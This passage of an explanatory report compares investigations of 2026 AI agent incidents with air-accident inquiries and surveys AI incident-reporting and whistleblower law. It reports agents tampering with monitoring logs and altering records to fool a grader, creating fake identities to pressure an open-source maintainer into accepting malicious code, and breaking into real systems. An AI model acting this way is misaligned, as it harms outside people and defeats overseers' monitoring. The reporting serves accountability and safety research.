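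The published findings give some reason to trust them. They were much more alarming than OpenAI's July statements, and the most embarrassing ones came after OpenAI had supplied more data, which a company attempting a cover-up would be unlikely to do. Greenblatt also publicly criticised the design of OpenAI's next model, Astra, about a week later, and showed no sign there of holding back to protect his future access.

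The review's narrow scope probably weakened it more than any softening of the language did. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators put this in a footnote because the wider pattern was outside their scope. Nine days later, Reuters reported that agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The review is strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it contains almost nothing about what managers knew, the subject on which OpenAI had the most to lose.

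OpenAI could also have published nothing. Platformer pointed out that no law required it to make so much detail public. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI used the findings to argue that voluntary access is not enough. Common Dreams reported that they called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies.

### Investigating one's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in one of its own tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The agents, which ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake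 identities to press its maintainer to accept it, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). AISI announced the incident a week after detecting it.

On 23 October, AISI followed up with an inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had behaved this way. Unlike the METR and Redwood team, AISI could replay the scenario and change one detail at a time. The model attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. This is evidence against the natural explanation that it had taken the scenario for a simulation, although it may not have believed what AISI told it. When AISI asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it did not lack the relevant moral knowledge.

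Replays can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario but said more often that they were being tested. Investigators can't tell from the number of attacks alone whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at recognising tests.

AISI was well placed to examine its own test. It had chosen to give the agents open internet access and turn off some safety filters, and it said so in its first disclosure. It also changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). But AISI had run the test as well as investigating it, so it had a reason to look harder at the model than at its own precautions. It also could not learn from replays what in Anthropic's training had produced the behaviour.

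Anthropic had the opposite interest and published its own assessment of the AISI incident in October. It noted that AISI had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, which helps Anthropic's case, but it also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Each organisation admitted what reflected badly on itself, and those admissions are more convincing than either's criticism of the other.

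Anthropic also investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic traced three of them to Irregular, a contractor that had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Meta blamed an error by the same contractor for a similar incident with one of its own models. Irregular said it had fixed the problems and was drawing up new standards for safe testing.

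A contractor's mistake explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they attacked them. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic could have blamed only the contractor's mistake, so this finding deserves some credit.

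Anthropic also reported finding no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This claim is harder for outsiders to assess because its reliability depends on how thoroughly the company searched. Irregular may have logs of the tests, but Anthropic controls the training records that might explain the recklessness. A company can investigate its own model more deeply than outsiders can, but readers have to trust the company about what it looked for and what it left out.

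### What a root-cause investigation needs

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had set out what a full investigation should involve. By then it had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. The table compares the access METR asked for, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access provided for the August review.

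| Access METR asked for | What the August review had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A bit over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
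| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | None; training was out of scope |

The training data matters most for finding the cause. If investigators searched it and found that agents had often cheated in this way during training and earned high scores for it, they would have a likely cause. They could then check it with an ablation test, training a model without those examples to see whether the behaviour weakens. Such tests could be very expensive for a large model. They would also require access to the material that AI companies guard most closely, so few are likely to offer it voluntarily.

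METR accepts that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower inquiries could come first to give the public and other companies the basic facts sooner. The August review is a fair test of that idea. The investigators published four weeks after agreeing on terms, about as fast as an NTSB preliminary report, and other developers learned from it that agents might tamper with the logs used to monitor them.

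But working quickly limited what the investigators could establish. After the first two days on site, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, and they were right to hold back. Investigators who work fast can safely publish counts and a sequence of events if they also state how much of the evidence they have seen, but they should take longer to name a motive. Somebody also needs to preserve whatever the longer investigation will require. In this case that includes the prototype, and OpenAI alone decides whether to keep it and who may run it.

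## How leaks distort investigations, and the rules against it

An insider's leak about a failure can give investigators evidence they would otherwise miss, as the Boeing employee's comment about the door plug could have done. But a leak from inside the investigation makes public what investigators already have, often before they have tested it, and can spoil evidence they have not yet collected.

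### What a published theory does to evidence

Witnesses absorb what they hear from others. In October 1992, an El Al cargo jet hit an apartment building in Amsterdam, and nobody filmed the impact. Ten months later, the psychologists Hans Crombag, Willem Wagenaar and Peter van Koppen asked 193 Dutch people whether they had seen the television film of it, and 55% said they had. The question implied that a film existed, and few respondents can have been at the scene, so the figure doesn't apply directly to eyewitnesses.

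In a 2003 experiment that came closer to the situation of real witnesses, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed pairs of people slightly different videos of the same event without telling them about the differences. After the pairs talked, 71% of participants reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen. Similarly, if ten witnesses repeat a leaked detail to an investigator, they may all have got it from the same newspaper.

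Experts are also open to suggestion. In 2006, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged a match years earlier. They told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had notoriously wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. The sample was tiny. The hint was strong, but so is the one an accident investigator gets from reading every day that a pilot was to blame.

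A leak can also make people less willing to speak in confidence. The best evidence is indirect. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law introduced confidentiality and protection from punishment together, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from confidentiality. Still, people who expect their interviews to appear in a newspaper no longer have much of the protection that the Danish law gave controllers.

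Air New Zealand's chief executive had staff destroy documents after the Erebus crash, saying he feared leaks. If that was his real reason, even the fear of leaks can lead people to destroy evidence.

### The USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, gunpowder exploded in the open breech of a 16-inch gun on the battleship USS Iowa, killing 47 sailors. Rear Admiral Richard Milligan began the Navy's inquiry the next day. He testified that the possibility of a deliberate act did not come up until 8 May, according to a 1990 review of the inquiry in the naval magazine Proceedings. It came up because Clayton Hartwig, who was in charge of the gun and died in the explosion, had named a shipmate as the beneficiary of his life insurance policy.

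The leaks started at almost the same time. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* traces them to Navy sources and dates the first to early May. The leakers claimed that Hartwig had put an electronic detonator between two bags of powder to kill himself after a homosexual affair with the shipmate went wrong. The shipmate denied any affair and any part in the explosion.

One sailor implicated Hartwig under intense questioning by Navy investigators, but took it back as soon as they asked him to sign a statement. He may have been repeating a theory that his questioners or the newspapers had given him. Navy officials kept using his words in documents and testimony without mentioning that he had withdrawn them.

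The detonator theory failed before the Navy announced its findings. The FBI's laboratory found that the residue in the gun did not fit an electronic device, and the Navy's own technicians confirmed this on 28 August. The Navy still suspected Hartwig, but now proposed that he had used a chemical igniter made of steel wool, brake fluid and calcium hypochlorite, a bleaching agent. On 7 September it publicly named him as the most likely person to have caused the explosion. At the same briefing, the Navy's second most senior officer conceded that there was no proof of an affair and denied that the leaks had come from the Navy.

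The investigators kept blaming the same person after their theory about the weapon failed, which looks like anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first idea. But the leaks may not have caused this, since the investigators already held the theory when somebody leaked it. Milligan said he inferred that the explosion was intentional because his technical team had run more than 20,000 tests and analyses and ruled out every accidental cause it could think of. The review in Proceedings found this convincing.

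The Navy's argument by elimination failed because its list of possible accidents was incomplete. Congress's investigators, the General Accounting Office (GAO), asked Sandia National Laboratories to check the Navy's work. Sandia dropped bags of real powder to imitate a rammer pushing them too far into the gun, and on 24 May 1990 the 18th drop caused an explosion. The Navy's ramming tests had used bags filled mostly with wooden pellets. Sandia found that a bag could explode when rammed hard if it had too few powder pellets in the layer beside its igniter charge, a danger nobody had recognised before.

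Sandia's final report, which Congress received as GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), also undercut the theory of a chemical igniter. The shells from the two neighbouring guns, which had not exploded, also had steel wool on them. The supposed brake fluid matched a product that sailors used to maintain the guns, and the Navy had poured a large amount of it into the barrel after the explosion to free the shell.

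GAO reported that Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove a deliberate act. The Navy's engineers still doubted that the rammer could have caused the explosion. In October 1991, 29 months after unnamed officials began accusing Hartwig, the new head of the Navy, Admiral Frank Kelso, said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against him and offered his family "sincere regrets".

The leaked claim about an electronic detonator was wrong by the scoring method used for the Tempe crash. The claims that Hartwig caused the explosion and had an affair were never settled, although the Navy looked for evidence of an affair and found none. The leakers accurately described what the investigators believed at the time, which is often all that a leak from an inquiry can show. The stories in May and the official finding in September came from the same inquiry, so neither independently confirmed the other,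 though a reader who saw both might have thought so.

Members of Congress mostly blamed the Navy's overconfidence and the fact that it was investigating itself. When a House panel published its criticisms, Representative Les Aspin said the investigation "fell into the trap of an excess of certitude", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast* (1990). The leaks made that overconfidence harder to correct. By the time Milligan signed his report in July, newspapers had been printing the theory for two months, and dropping it would have meant admitting that Navy officials had smeared a dead man.

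### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) led the investigation. The NTSB joined because American companies made the aircraft and its engines.

The trade publication The Air Current reported on 8 July that investigators were focusing on the engines' fuel control switches. In its preliminary report four days later, the AAIB found that both switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after take-off. They moved back about ten seconds later, but the engines could not recover in time. The AAIB also paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit voice recorder, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. It didn't identify who said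 what.

On 16 July, The Wall Street Journal reported that the first officer had asked the question and that the recording pointed to the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal. It cited people familiar with an early assessment by US officials. The AAIB called selective and unverified reporting "irresponsible", and Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB called the recent media reports "premature and speculative". Both agencies objected to the story's timing but disputed no particular fact, so their rebukes gave readers little reason to think the story was false.

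The Journal reported in November 2025 that the two agencies had clashed from the start. According to unnamed sources, Homendy had stopped American specialists from travelling to a remote Indian laboratory to examine the recorders because she was worried about their safety, and had threatened to withdraw US support.

| Leaked claim | Source | Official evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators were concentrating on the fuel switches | The Air Current, 8 July 2025 | The AAIB reported on 12 July that both had moved to "cutoff" | Confirmed |
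| The first officer asked the question about the switches | The Wall Street Journal, 16 July 2025 | The AAIB confirmed the exchange but not who spoke | Never settled |
| The captain turned the switches off | The Wall Street Journal, 16 July 2025 | No finding | Never settled |
| US and Indian investigators clashed over the recorders | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | No finding | Never settled |

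These verdicts are provisional. According to Mehta, in *Air India AI 171 Crash*, the Indian government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report was nearly complete and asked for another two to three weeks. It had earlier told the court to expect the report by mid-September, and then by the end of October.

The leak about the captain may be correct, but it has made the remaining work harder. In July 2026, the AAIB disclosed in a court filing that the investigation included a psychological autopsy, an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The filing did not name the person, according to The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026), but anyone who remembered the Journal's story would assume it was the captain. If so, colleagues and relatives who spoke after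 that story appeared already knew what he was suspected of. Some may have reinterpreted an ordinary bad mood as a warning sign, and others may have left out real warning signs to protect him.

Public statements can also distort an investigation in the captain's favour. In November 2025, a Supreme Court judge told Sabharwal's father that nobody could blame his son, and dismissed the foreign coverage as "nasty reporting". The judge was being kind to a grieving man, but the AAIB had not finished its analysis. If it finds that the captain moved the switches, it will have to contradict a Supreme Court judge.

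### Whether the leaks guarded against a cover-up

One serious argument for the Air India leaks is that they protected the public. The AAIB belongs to India's civil aviation ministry, and the petitioners' lawyers told the Supreme Court that three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator, Mehta reported. Officials in that position might prefer a vague finding to one that embarrassed the national airline industry. Making the contents of the recording public makes them much harder to leave out of the report.

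A China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Two months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that US officials' early assessment of the flight data pointed to a deliberate act by somebody in the cockpit. The Chinese government published very little and had still not released a final report by the third anniversary, so for years the leak was the public's most informative account.

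The argument is weaker for India, because the AAIB itself published the two most damaging facts, the movement of the switches and the pilots' exchange. The Air Current's story might have made it harder for the AAIB to omit the switches, but the agency must have written most of its report by then. The Journal's July story came after publication and mainly added a name.

The United States also has an official way to object. Under international rules, India must send it a draft of the final report for comment. If India rejects the comments, the United States can ask India to attach them to the report. The NTSB can also publish its comments itself, as it did in December 2022 after Ethiopia left them out of the final report on a Boeing 737 MAX crash. This safeguard doesn't help if a country never finishes its report.

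A leak also guards only against the cover-up that the leaker fears. Sabharwal's father and a pilots' group have asked the court for a new inquiry because they don't trust the existing one. In September 2026, the Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American campaign group, accused the AAIB of withholding maintenance records and flight data. The AAIB replied that its team was examining documents the group had passed on through a British expert, according to Gajara's *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data*. A leak of American officials' views about the captain did not reassure people who suspect a fault in the aircraft, because the manufacturer is American too.

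### The international rules

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The annex's rules on information are meant to protect witnesses and evidence without letting an investigating country stay silent indefinitely.

- **Protected records.** The investigating country may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information or investigators' opinions for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The final report may include such material only where it is relevant to the analysis.
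- **Participants.** Other countries' representatives and their advisers, including manufacturers, may not reveal the progress or findings of an investigation without the investigating country's consent.
- **Draft reports.** No country may circulate or publish a draft without the same consent.
- **Deadlines.** The investigating country sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise make an interim statement on each anniversary.

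If the Journal's sources were describing what US representatives had learned in the Air India investigation, somebody probably broke the rule on participants. The rule is hard to enforce because the country running an investigation can't punish a source it can't identify, and it has little power over a foreign official even if it identifies them.

A government can also use the rules to prevent outside scrutiny. In a July 2026 filing, the AAIB told the Supreme Court that there was an "absolute statutory prohibition" on disclosing the cockpit recordings to any outside committee or the public, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). It relied on Indian regulations; Annex 13 is less strict because it lets an authority weigh the benefits of disclosure. The AAIB also argued that the law left no room for a parallel investigation, according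 to Yadav, in *Air India crash report likely in Oct*. Under these two positions, nobody outside the official process could check the AAIB's reading of the recordings.

### How the NTSB disciplined Tesla and Boeing

The American rule, section 831.13 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter on companies. A party may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, unless the investigator in charge approves. As an exception for safety, a party may tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a danger, as long as it informs the NTSB before making a planned change.

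Tesla broke with this system in 2018. On 23 March, a Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. A week later, Tesla wrote on its blog that earlier in the drive the car had warned him several times to hold the wheel, and that it had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

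Both statements were true, but Tesla had left out what its own system did. The NTSB later reported that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that in the final seconds the car had steered towards the barrier and sped up. In April, Tesla went further and told reporters that the crash could have happened only because Huang was not paying attention.

The NTSB removed Tesla as a party on 12 April, saying that releasing incomplete information often leads to wrong assumptions about the cause. Tesla said that it had chosen to leave because the agreement stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot. In 2020, the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers. Tesla had been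 partly right about Huang, but it had not acknowledged its own part in the crash.

Boeing's case in 2024 was less straightforward because the company was accepting responsibility rather than blaming an outsider. A Boeing executive told reporters that the company knew which crew had closed the door plug. But the executive had singled out one group of workers without adequate evidence, and the NTSB objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for a culprit. Boeing apologised and said it had only meant to explain what it was doing to improve.

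The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the August hearing, though the company remained a party to the investigation. The NTSB also said it would give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was already examining whether Boeing had broken an earlier settlement over the 737 MAX.

Expulsion is an odd punishment because it also frees the company from the agreement that kept it quiet. A company that cares more about headlines than about access to the investigation may prefer to be expelled, as Tesla apparently did. Boeing's penalty was probably better, because Boeing lost access to information it valued but remained a party to the investigation, bound by its rules. Either penalty works only on a company that wants something from the investigators.

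Neither Annex 13 nor the American rule binds the press, so The Air Current and The Wall Street Journal broke no investigation rule by publishing what they learned, even if their sources had promised confidentiality. The rules can reduce leaks, but after one happens, investigators can do little except complain, as the AAIB and Homendy did.

### The dangers of official silence

Strict confidentiality also causes problems, because people want an explanation and will accept a bad one. In the month between the Air India crash and the preliminary report, the authorities said very little about the cause. Fabricated reports circulated on social media, including one made to look like the AAIB's preliminary report, and the Indian government's fact-checking unit had to tell people it was fake. Such a forgery is believable because it looks like a leaked draft, and if the agency has published nothing,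 readers have no genuine document to compare it with.

Official statements that give little detail can cause confusion even when they're accurate. On 29 July 2026, the Indian government announced that an examination of a 787's fuel switch had found no abnormality in its locking mechanism. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) described it as the switch from the crashed aircraft. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) linked the test to a different flight, on which a pilot had reported a defect that February. If the second version is right, the test provides little evidence about the switches on Flight 171, yet many people must have read that investigators had cleared those switches.

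The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has pressed governments to publish sooner. In 2025, it reported that governments had published final reports for only 57% of accidents from 2018 to 2023. IATA mainly argues that airlines, manufacturers and regulators can't learn from a report they haven't seen. Its members also benefit when investigators clear an airline early, but that doesn't weaken the argument, because passengers need the lessons too.

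Publishing on time doesn't necessarily end speculation. The AAIB met the 30-day deadline, but it revealed the pilots' exchange without saying who spoke, which left the public to guess which pilot had said what. Four days later, the Journal printed one of the two possible answers. An unnamed source told Lalitha (2026), in *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready*, that heavy criticism of the preliminary report was why the final one was taking so long. If that is true, a badly judged disclosure delayed the full account. The AAIB might have done better to leave out the exchange until it could explain it, or to publish enough of the transcript for readers to understand the context.

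After that experience, a pilots' body opposed an interim report on the anniversary because it would cause confusion, according to Gajara, in *AI-171 Crash*. The AAIB's statement on 12 June 2026, a year after the crash, avoided that risk by disclosing very little, so readers who wanted to know more had only the leaks. The AAIB said it was still analysing the evidence and asked the media and the public not to speculate, according to Prokerala's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reported that the AAIB also stressed that the preliminary report had never been meant to assign blame.

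After the Washington collision, the NTSB instead released conflicting early data openly. Three days after the accident, its investigators told reporters that the jet's recorder put the collision at about 325 feet, give or take 25, while the control tower's display had shown the helicopter at 200 feet, and that they could not yet explain the difference. Their first figure was too high, since the final one was 278 feet, but they had called it preliminary and had given the conflicting reading with it. Reporters could see from the start, without a leak, that the helicopter's altitude was an open question.

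## What the law lets AI insiders disclose and makes companies report

Laws on AI incidents are much newer and cover less than the rules for air accident investigators, which governments have refined since the 1940s. The AI laws mainly set out what a company must tell the authorities about a failure, and when it may not punish an employee for reporting one to them.

### What companies must report

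Of the two main American laws, only California's is in force. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
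- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

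The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly identical definitions but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off its own conclusion. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, also notes that New York's regulator can write further rules, a broad power that California's agency lacks.

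In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act sets no fixed deadline, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

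| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
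| Later findings | The company may amend its report | The company may amend its report | Final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, under the code |
| What others see | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislature, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | No routine publication |

Both American laws also require companies to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

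The public will not normally see any of these reports. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. California may choose to pass a report to the federal government or another state agency, so an official investigator could receive one that way. Members of the public can file reports too. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have filed one in California, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

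The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets a penalty for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. Like Yahoo's fine, penalties of this size are likely to deter concealment only if a company expects to be caught.

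These state laws may not last in their present form. DWT warned in the spring that both could be prime targets for a challenge, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Congress now seems less likely to override them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

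### How the 2026 incidents fit these laws

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages would not have been reportable under California's law, even if the law had been in force when staff discussed them in 2025. Eight people died, which is far below the law's threshold, and OpenAI's failure to call the police does not match any of the three kinds of chatbot behavior on the state's list.

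The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer case. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents had altered some records of their own actions, apparently to fool an automated grader. They were being tested at the time, but on hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not cover them. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it could honestly answer either way. Since the reports are confidential, outsiders can't find out how it answered unless the company or the state tells them.

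The length of the deadline could matter a great deal. OpenAI's staff learned on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software service. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, the California report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The New York report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. With a report on 8 July, somebody outside the company would have known about the takeover before the break-in, but this might not have prevented anything, because neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to stop a test.

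The German wiki incident exposed a different gap. The European code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that agents filling a wiki with posts fit neither category cleanly. Anyone could edit the site, and its moderator lost time but didn't suffer serious harm. One researcher argued that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which would bring the incident closer to a security breach. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, but without a clear category there was no clear deadline, so nobody can easily show that the report was late.

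California's reporting form also leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the model was in internal use, but not the cause. If the company later finds the cause, it may amend its report but doesn't have to. Microsoft left its mistaken account of the stolen key uncorrected for months, and a company in California could leave a mistaken early report uncorrected indefinitely.

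Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that lied about a model helping to build a weapon might violate this rule, but one that played down a smaller incident probably would not, because the rule covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it.

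The European code is better on this point. Signatories are expected to provide an analysis of the root cause, regular updates while the incident is unresolved, and a final report, which only the authorities receive. They aren't clearly obliged to do any of this for an event outside the code's categories, such as the wiki incident.

### Which insiders the law protects

California gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that it is unclear who counts as covered, and notes that the law protects only people whose employment contracts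 fall under California law.

Suppose a safety researcher and an engineer who maintains servers both see agents take over an internal service, and both reasonably fear a catastrophe. The researcher can probably report the danger itself. The engineer may have to wait until the company breaks a rule, for example by failing to report the incident within 15 days. The law would not cover a contractor who saw the same thing, because it refers only to employees.

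The employee must also choose the right recipient. The law lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list reporters or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their own incident reports to that office. An employee who reported a danger through the office's public form might have to argue that the protection applied.

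Within those limits the protection is fairly strong. The company may not use a contract to block a protected report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief during a case, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees. Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law for the secure channel and for requiring companies to remind staff of their rights.

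New York's RAISE Act has no section on insiders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists "not fire employees that flag risks" among the four duties in an earlier account of the bill, but the final text dropped that duty. New York's general labour law already protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

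Federal law has no general equivalent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the federal government that the agents were dangerous, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

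The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. That threshold is much lower than California's, which is 50 deaths or injuries. The Act would also stop companies from using advance arbitration agreements to keep these disputes out of court. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it had not been adopted when they wrote in August. Grassley's original bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

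### When an insider may go to the press

European law is unusual in protecting some people who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a public disclosure in two situations:

- The person first reported to the authorities, with or without reporting inside the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
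- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

A person who meets these conditions is also not liable for revealing a trade secret if they had reason to think the disclosure was necessary to expose the breach. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees.

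The second situation fits AI incidents quite well, since a company may delete its logs after 30 days, long before an authority has to reply. However, the directive covers breaches of EU law and acts that defeat that law's purpose, and an incident that no rule requires anyone to report may be neither. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to the AI Office through the secure reporting tool it opened in November 2025, but can't count on European law to stop an American employer from firing them.

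American law seldom protects private-sector employees who disclose information to the press. In 2007, Boeing fired two auditors who had spoken to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the main law protecting corporate whistleblowers did not cover them, because it applied only to reports made to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. The court did not need to decide whether the auditors were right about the controls.

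Government employees have more freedom to speak to the press. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off long flights during a hijacking alert. The agency dropped the plan and later fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because no statute had specifically prohibited the disclosure. The law that protected him refers to a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that Grassley's bill would apply to AI. But the bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, so an AI engineer who went to a reporter, as MacLean did, would still be at risk.

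Lawmakers have sensible reasons to treat disclosures to regulators and reporters differently. A regulator can keep a document secret while checking it, and may be able to demand the rest of the file, so an insider's misunderstanding need not harm anyone. A newspaper can't undo publication if the insider turns out to be wrong. Lawmakers can therefore protect reports to regulators with little harm to companies, which gives companies less reason to oppose the protections.

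A 2016 federal law likewise protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The company could sue someone who gave the same information to a reporter, even if it concerned a real danger. This law also might not protect someone who told an official about a danger that broke no law.

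Under this approach, however, the public may never learn what the insider reported. California exempts both employees' and companies' reports from its public records law. An American insider who goes to a newspaper after the authorities do nothing usually loses the protection that came with the first report, whereas European law may protect a public disclosure at that point.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

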